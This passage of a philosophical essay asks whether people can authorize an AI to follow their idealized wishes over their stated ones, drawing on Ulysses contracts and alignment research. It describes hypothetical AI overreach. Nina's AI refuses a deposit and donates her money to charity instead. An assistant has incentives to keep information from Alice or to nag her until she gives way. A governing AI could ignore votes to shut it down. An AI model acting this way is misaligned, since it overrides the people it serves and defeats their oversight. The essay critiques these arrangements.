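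Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose governing how preferences develop. They say people have several layers of preference, from passing urges through practical goals to identity and abstract values. All of these change, partly because of the tools people use and the questions researchers ask them. Since an AI system will influence this process anyway, Kanwal and Tran want designers to keep its influence within limits. They want a person's values to develop in a way that is coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection, and that leaves the person more capable.

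Most of these conditions concern how a person changes, so they could rule out a deceptive assistant even if Alice ended up delighted with it. Requiring reflective endorsement is less helpful because it doesn't settle when she should reflect. If her endorsement afterwards is enough, the assistant has a reason to produce it, as under final reward. If she must endorse the change beforehand, she may never be able to outgrow her present outlook. Requiring coherence is also a problem because, as *The Desire Machine* points out, an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of those she had at five, yet nobody thinks she went wrong by growing up.

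*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population. It examines how the strength of an AI's alignment interacts with a changing environment, the structure of social networks and differences between people. It also points out that even a personalized assistant can treat its current model of the user as fixed.

### What a self-binding instruction would add

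Alice's original instruction covered every future request and had no end date. She could have written a more careful one, with a weight, a trigger and a rule for release:

- If she asks for fast food after nine in the evening, the assistant should give her plan a weight of 0.8.
- At other times, the plan's weight is 0.2.
- The instruction ends after three months, or once she has asked to cancel it on three separate mornings.

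With the ratings from before, refusing a late-night request scores 8.4 and ordering scores 4.2, so the assistant refuses. At lunchtime, refusing scores 3.6 and ordering scores 7.8, so it orders.

An instruction like this would fill a gap in the model of Carroll and colleagues. Their reward functions score what happens in the world, so a person can't use one to state directly which changes in herself she would welcome, a limitation they acknowledge. In her instruction, Alice tells the assistant which changes of mind to resist and which to accept. The rule for release also limits the freezing that initial reward would cause. The instruction wouldn't be hard to express mathematically. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have decided how to score a whole course of events, they can turn the problem into an ordinary decision process by recording the history in the state, which here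 would only require the assistant to keep count of Alice's mornings.

Requiring the wish to cancel to recur on three mornings also helps screen out passing moods. If the wish came at random on one day in five, it would come on three given days less than 1 percent of the time. A real craving might well last three days, so the rule would screen out passing moods better than cravings.

But earlier Alice chose the 0.8, and later Alice can object to that number as easily as to not getting the burger. The instruction records how earlier Alice wants the dispute settled, and the assistant's designers still need a reason to follow it. They can't appeal to incapacity, since Alice can still understand what she is ordering when she is hungry. The Mindanao bank also held competent savers to their commitments, and Alice's three-month limit makes her instruction more like the bank's locked account than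 like the nobleman's document.

The assistant can also influence the trigger and the release. If its training rewards it by earlier Alice's standards, it will do better if the release never comes, so it has an incentive to keep her from reading anything that might change her mind about the diet. If its training rewards it by later Alice's standards, it has an incentive to keep bringing up burgers until she cancels. Marijke's doctors could face a similar conflict of interest, and Dutch law brings in an independent psychiatrist and a judge. Alice would need someone other than the assistant to confirm that she had met her own conditions for release, and that the assistant hadn't steered her towards or away from them.

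## Whether people can authorize an AI to follow their idealized wishes

Alice's instruction about fast food told her assistant which requests to refuse and for how long. A more ambitious instruction would tell an AI to follow her idealized wishes, whatever they turn out to be, and to carry on if she objects. Ulysses contracts seem to offer a precedent, and the argument from them is strongest in this form:

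1. A person may authorize others to hold them to a decision and to ignore their later attempts to withdraw it.
2. Others may do this because the decision expresses the person's values better than the later refusal does, not because it came first.
3. A person's current wishes can stand to their idealized wishes as P's refusal during mania stands to the request he made when well. Mania distorts his refusal, and ignorance, haste and prejudice distort current wishes.
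4. A person can recognize this about themselves, and can ask an AI to follow their idealized wishes and ignore their later objections.
5. The AI may therefore do so, and it has the person's consent.

Premise 2 is close to Franklin-Hall's condition, and under it the nobleman's wife could not hold him to ideals he has given up. Under Premise 4, the person has actually made a request, so the defender doesn't have to claim that people consent to whatever they would consent to if they were wiser.

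Two sample mandates show how much the argument can support. Nina trades currencies from home and has a personal AI that runs her accounts. Last year she roughly broke even on her evening trades and lost £9,000 on the ones she made after midnight. One Sunday afternoon she gives the AI two mandates. The first is "do not let me trade after midnight". The second is "do what I would want on reflection", even if she objects at the time. Later that week she asks the AI to pay the deposit on a flat. It calculates that, with more knowledge and years to think, she would give most of the money to a malaria charity, so it refuses and makes the donation.

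| | "Do not let me trade after midnight" | "Do what I would want on reflection" |
|---|---|---|
| Authorizing self | Nina on Sunday afternoon | Nina on Sunday afternoon |
| Bound self | Nina after midnight | Nina whenever she disagrees |
| Enforcer | The AI, which can block her trades | The AI, by any means it controls |
| Trigger | An order to trade between midnight and 7 a.m. | A difference between what she asks for and what she would want on reflection |
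| Content | Refuse the order | Unknown until the AI works it out |
| Way out | 7 a.m., and she can cancel the mandate any afternoon | None stated |

### The reflective self did not sign

P signs when he is well and refuses when he is manic, and both of these selves exist. The open mandate adds a third self, the reflective Nina, who exists only in the AI's calculations. She would presumably approve of the donation, but she has never actually requested anything. Predicting that she would sign doesn't amount to her signing, just as predicting that a patient would refuse treatment doesn't amount to a refusal. Any authority the AI has must therefore come from the Nina who spoke to it on Sunday.

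P's request deserves priority over his refusal partly because he was in a better state of mind when he made it. Nina was no better placed to judge on Sunday, when she gave the mandate, than on Thursday, when she asked for the flat. She was sober and rested on both days, with the same gaps in her knowledge and the same prejudices. If those faults make her Thursday request too unreliable to follow, they also cast doubt on the mandate. If her judgment was good enough to give the mandate, it should be good enough to cancel it.

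Defenders can reply that people often know they are unreliable without knowing which of their judgments are wrong. Someone with a poor sense of direction might ask a friend to navigate and want the friend to ignore them if they suddenly feel sure they should turn left. Nina's wish to be guided by her better-informed self is also one of her current wishes, so an AI that ignored it would not be respecting her as she is.

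This is a good reason to give the mandate some weight, but her wish for the flat is a current wish too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written about the limits of idealized values, asks why people's wishes about how to form their values should outrank everything else they want. The driver and the navigator don't face this problem, because they want to reach the same address and will both know when they arrive.

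### Whether Nina must care what her reflective self wants

Philosophers met a similar difficulty when they tried to define what is good for a person. Peter Railton suggested in 1986 that it is what the person's fully informed self would want their actual self to want. Shemmer (2011) retraces the reasoning behind this definition in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. A person's good can't simply be whatever they want, since they may want a drug without knowing what it will do to them. Nor can it be whatever they would want if fully informed, since a labourer who had learned mathematics and enjoyed proving theorems might want to spend his days on a hard problem, which is no use to the labourer as he is. An AI with Nina's open mandate would be applying something like Railton's test.

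Connie Rosati (1995) objected that a person may not care what this adviser wants. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how much this hurts them, her ideal adviser must be able to feel what they feel. If the woman lacks that ability, the adviser's wishes need not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate dessert because an imaginary chocolate-lover wants her to. The woman may say that the informed person is "not really her", a phrase Shemmer quotes from Rosati. Nina could say the same. Her reflective self might have imagined the illness of thousands of children in detail and been changed by it, while Nina has only read the charity's leaflet.

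Rosati also doubted that such an adviser is possible. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of cheerful obtuseness, the adviser would have to appreciate each as someone living it would. But the sort of person who can appreciate one normally can't fully appreciate the other. An adviser who could appreciate both might have no settled personality, and so no basis for preferring either. Norlin thinks this shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that Rosati might accept a weaker standard, under which the adviser knows only as much as the person is capable of knowing. Nina would find that adviser easier to recognize as herself, but it would have fewer grounds for overruling her.

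Rosati was unsure how much her first objection proved. She allowed that the informed standpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that led someone to seek it. This helps the defender, because Nina did seek it. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's related objection that the theory leaves out people's ideals about what kind of person to be. He proposes counting those ideals among a person's motivations. If Nina has always wanted to be more generous, the donation serves something she already cares about, so she can't dismiss it as a stranger's idea.

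That gives her a reason to listen to the AI, but it doesn't yet give the AI permission to spend her money. Similarly, a surgeon whose advice addresses a patient's deepest concerns still needs consent to operate.

Shemmer finds another gap in Railton's proposal. The informed self needs some standard for deciding what to want for the actual self. If it wanted leisure for itself and hard work for the actual self, nobody would conclude that hard work was good for the actual self. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was supposed to define what is good for someone.

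Shemmer proposes instead that, at a minimum, the actual person, or someone they reasonably trust, must be able in principle to see why the advice makes sense. Otherwise the advice "becomes an imposition". Suppose the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and wants the actual self to follow. The actual self has no reason to obey. In the case of Nina's donation, her reflective self may have learned something about malaria that would persuade Nina if she heard it, or may just have become a different kind of person.

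### What the open mandate tells the AI to do

Carlsmith's more basic worry is that there may be no single reflective self to consult. He has long been drawn to the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of them would value, but he finds it hard to say which version. A being with full information about the world would need a mind far larger than any human's. He imagines one that grew from his own, with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favourite world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, and it can't explain the appeal to him. Given the choice between creating that world and one full of happy puppies, he would be tempted to choose the puppies. He can't tell whether that would be a terrible mistake or a sensible decision to ignore an alien.

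The same problem arises in a more ordinary example from Carlsmith, in which a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. If his idealized self has read everything, it has read the novel and is an egoist. He would call this change brainwashing before reading the novel but insight afterwards. The order of reading may also matter, since people may judge all later ideas by those they met early.

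Someone therefore has to choose a procedure for idealizing Nina. Full information alone doesn't settle how to resolve conflicts between her values, or how much weight to give a tidy principle against a strong intuition. The AI could use whatever procedure Nina now favours, but she may never have thought about it, and her present view of good reflection could be one of her mistakes. Letting her idealized self choose the procedure is circular, because the AI needs a procedure to work out what that self would choose. That self's approval is also too easy a test, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

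In practice the AI or its developer would choose the procedure, and so would decide much of what Nina had authorized. A medical proxy's decisions are also unknown in advance, but there is usually an answer to what the patient would have said, even if nobody can find it. There may be no definite answer to what Nina's open mandate authorizes until someone picks a procedure.

Carlsmith admits that this may matter less than it seems. Different procedures might lead to similar conclusions, and even if they don't, they may all rule some things out. Hardly any reflective version of him would want to torture cats, for example. Nina could tell the AI to act only where every plausible procedure gives the same result. This would make the mandate much safer, and would probably exclude the donation, since some thoughtful people buy flats. The mandate would then mostly cover mistakes that Nina would want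 to avoid anyway, such as buying a flat without noticing in the survey that it is sinking. The AI can prevent most of these by telling her about them.

Nina could also be idealized in small steps, with each version of her approving the next step, which Carlsmith considers reasonable. If she takes the steps herself by reading, talking to people and thinking it over, she can stop at any point. But the wishes she ends up with are then her actual wishes, so the AI has no objection of hers to override.

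### Disagreement as the trigger

P listed fast speech, grandiosity and going travelling as signs of mania, which others can observe whether or not he agrees to treatment. The AI can tell whether the midnight mandate applies by checking the time. The open mandate takes effect when the AI's estimate of Nina's reflective wishes differs from what she is asking for, even if nothing else is wrong with her. It has the AI treat every disagreement almost as a symptom, which the nobleman's wife could not honestly do.

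Authorizing an AI to follow a person's idealized wishes would be risky even if the AI were very accurate. Suppose Nina makes 2,000 yes-or-no decisions, 95 percent of which match what she would want on reflection, and the AI estimates her reflective wishes with 95 percent accuracy, making mistakes unrelated to hers. Nina gets 100 decisions wrong, and the AI is right about 95 of them. She gets 1,900 right, and the AI is wrong about 95 of those. So they disagree 190 times, and the AI is right in exactly half of these cases, which are the only ones where the authorization makes a difference.

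If the AI's accuracy rises to 99 percent, they disagree 118 times and the AI is wrong in 19 of them, or about one in six. That might be acceptable for small purchases. But nobody could measure the 99 percent, because nobody can ask the reflective Nina whether the AI has understood her. Researchers can test a medical predictor, by contrast, against the answers of competent people. The AI could limit itself to cases where it is highly confident, but without her answers, checking whether that confidence was justified would be equally hard.

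### A competent person and no judge

Nina has decision-making capacity at midnight and on Thursday afternoon, so both mandates are capacity-insensitive. Gergel and Owen reject that form of self-binding in psychiatry, so anyone defending either mandate has to show why that form is acceptable here.

The case for the midnight mandate is fairly good. A year of losses is evidence that Nina trades badly when tired. She probably still wants to keep her money when she places the order, so her Sunday decision serves a value she holds at that moment. She can lose at most a night's trading, and she is free by seven in the morning, whereas the Philippine bank restricted competent savers for much longer.

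Standing and Lawlor compared a patient who is becoming ill with the same patient when well. Under the open mandate, the AI instead compares Nina with a version of her who knows more and has thought for longer. Everyone falls short of such a version all the time, so if that were enough to justify overruling people, an AI could overrule anyone about anything. Nina, unlike everyone else, agreed to the mandate, so the case for overruling her rests entirely on that agreement. But a competent person can normally withdraw from an agreement that benefits only herself.

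The AI also has too many jobs. It works out what Nina would want, decides that she disagrees, dismisses her objection and moves the money. Dutch law divides the equivalent tasks in Marijke's case among her care manager, an independent psychiatrist, a prosecutor and a judge. Even with wax in their ears, Ulysses's crew could see the mast and the island for themselves.

Nina could name a friend to review the AI's decisions. Shemmer's condition suggests that the friend should look for a justification that someone Nina has reason to trust can follow. A friend could check the midnight mandate by reading the account history. She could also follow an argument for giving to charity, and might tell the AI that Nina has heard it before and wasn't persuaded. She could not review a conclusion at Yudkowsky's long distance, because she would probably understand it no better than Nina. A second AI might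 understand it, but if developers trained both systems in similar ways, the second could easily share the first one's mistakes.

### Approval that the AI helped to produce

On Monday morning, Nina can check how the currency moved overnight and decide whether she is glad that the AI stopped her. The reflective Nina can never ratify the donation in this way. The actual Nina might come to approve of it, but her approval would be weak evidence for several reasons.

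In *Uncomfortable Decisions*, Bloom and Paul discuss an economist who might let a benevolent AI choose between two job offers. Paul points out that a career changes the person who pursues it. Someone might rate her happiness at +4 as a dentist and +2 as a pianist, yet as a pianist she would call her life much more satisfying. She would be glad of whichever career she had chosen. If she lets the AI choose, she can't know whether it has satisfied her original preferences or replaced them.

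Bloom is less worried. He thinks people would be comfortable with the AI's analysis as long as they made the final choice themselves. He also notes that the effect isn't limited to great decisions, because people come to prefer whatever they picked, even when they didn't know what they were picking. But this makes Nina's later approval even less informative. She may come to like having been generous even if the AI misjudged what she would want on reflection.

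The AI can also argue for its view. In the Singapore study of AI medical proxies, people changed their minds and agreed with the agent in almost half of the cases where it had contradicted them, although it gave its argument only once in each case, in writing. Nina's AI has read her messages, talks to her every day, and can choose a moment when she is likely to agree. If she changed her mind, neither she nor an observer could easily tell whether she did so for good reasons.

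The same worry applies to the mandate itself. Courts can set aside a gift if someone the giver depended on, such as a doctor or a solicitor, used that position to obtain it. If Nina thought of the open mandate after months of conversation in which her AI mentioned how often she regrets things, a court would have reason to ask whose idea it was. The midnight mandate is less suspect because she can point to the £9,000.

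### Shrinking the mandate, or only giving advice

Defenders of the open mandate can accept a much narrower one that is still useful. Nina could limit it to payments over £5,000 and let it expire after six months. She could allow the AI to delay a payment for two days and explain its reasons, but never to spend her money on anything else. These limits specify in advance when the AI may act and what it may do, and they make any mistake easy to reverse. On Thursday the AI would hold the deposit, tell her about the malaria charity, and pay on Saturday if she still wanted the flat.

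Revocation is the hardest term to get right. If Nina can cancel the mandate at any moment, it is ordinary delegation, like asking an accountant to handle her taxes, and needs no Ulysses contract to justify it. But if she can cancel only when the AI is satisfied that she has reflected enough, the AI decides when its own power ends. A fixed delay avoids both problems. Nina could, for example, cancel by asking on two consecutive afternoons, without the AI judging her reasons.

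The AI could also give up the power to override her and only advise her. Bloom and Paul disagree about how people should weigh a major decision, but they agree that people want to make the final choice themselves and that most are happy to take information from almost any source. Carlsmith reaches a similar view. He imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere, see other people's lives clearly, and report back. He would be inclined to listen to its warnings, but he denies that any hypothetical self has authority over him unless he grants it that authority. When a friend worried that his idealized self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self.

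Advice would preserve most of the appeal of following idealized wishes. If the reflective Nina has learned something that matters, the AI can tell the actual Nina, who can then come to want the same thing herself. She won't act on advice she can't understand, and that is a real loss if the AI is right. In Yudkowsky's example of slavery, people who found the case for abolition hard to grasp would have gone on owning slaves. But slavery was wrong because of what it did to the enslaved, who never agreed to it. Their moral claims were a reason to stop the slaveholders, whether or not the slaveholders had authorized it.

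Advice is much less useful for the midnight mandate because Nina already knows why she shouldn't trade at one in the morning. She needs the AI to block the order. The case for override rather than advice is therefore strongest when she knows exactly what she is asking the AI to prevent, and weakest when she doesn't.

### Authorizing an AI on behalf of everyone

Coherent extrapolated volition would apply to all of humankind, so one person's mandate could not authorize it. The obvious precedent is a constitution, which limits what later majorities may do. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) describes the difficulty of reconciling the consent of the governed with a constitutional convention that pre-empts their later consent. Individual self-binding seems to offer an answer, because Ulysses also pre-empted his own later consent and nobody thinks he enslaved himself.

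Elster once found this comparison more convincing, and in the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with changing his mind. Seip told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially self-binding. He points out that even Ulysses not only had himself tied up but also put wax in the rowers' ears. The rowers didn't choose the wax or the route, and they would have drowned with him if his plan had failed.

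Suppose a country held a referendum on letting an AI govern by its people's idealized wishes. If 60 percent of adults voted and 55 percent of them said yes, about a third of adults would have authorized the AI. The arrangement might be a Ulysses contract for them, with all the problems of Nina's open mandate, but they would have imposed it on everyone else. Children, foreigners and people not yet born could not vote, though a superintelligent AI would affect them too.

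A defender can fairly answer that many constitutions are legitimate even though they bind people who never agreed to them. But people usually attribute that legitimacy to citizens' power to vote governments out, argue in court about what the constitution means, and amend it, rather than to consent. An AI that followed idealized wishes could treat a vote to amend its mandate as one more current wish, to be weighed against what the voters would want on reflection. The AI would then lack the features that make rules tolerable to people who didn't choose them.

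Yudkowsky's safeguards don't solve this. Requiring extrapolated wishes to agree protects people from being sacrificed to a narrow majority of extrapolated selves. But both that requirement and the shutdown provision depend on what people would want, not on what they say. Even if everyone alive voted to switch the machine off, neither safeguard would require it to stop if it had calculated that they would change their minds on reflection.

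### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of several large AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should give AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. She also cited its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide less well. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both spoke against a handover without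 naming Anthropic.

Amodei responded on the day of the report. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that Axios had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report. Amodei also accused rival executives of using phrases about human control for commercial and political effect while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

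Williams (2026) disputes the denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, arguing that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at the company. Castro, by contrast, suggests that the executives may be closer to one another in practice than they sound.

Amodei's distinction resembles the one between Nina's two mandates. A passenger in a driverless car gives up the steering but chooses the destination, and can see whether the car has arrived. An AI that governed would also choose society's goals. Mills reports that people who favour handing over more decisions often cite driverless cars, arguing that once the cars are safer, people should drive much less. This is a good argument about driving, because nearly all passengers want to arrive safely, but it is much weaker for decisions about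 a society's goals, because people disagree about what would count as a better result.

This argument from safety also differs from the Ulysses analogy because it relies on the AI's better decisions, and would apply just as well to people who had refused. A defender who wants the public's consent would still have to ask for it, and some people in the industry seem to think the question is already closed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has criticized what he calls a "silent consensus" that machines will take over running society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said in a lecture that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which Ball adapted from the same lecture and wrote in a personal capacity,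 considers how people can keep control of their institutions.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to end up ruling everyone. He told Teslo that he didn't prefer this outcome, but he could see no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and he feared extinction more. He was making a forecast, which may be right. P, by contrast, asks his doctors to admit him early because he prefers that to another episode like the last one, and he could have decided not to ask. People who believe that an AI will govern them whatever they say do not authorize it by going along with it.
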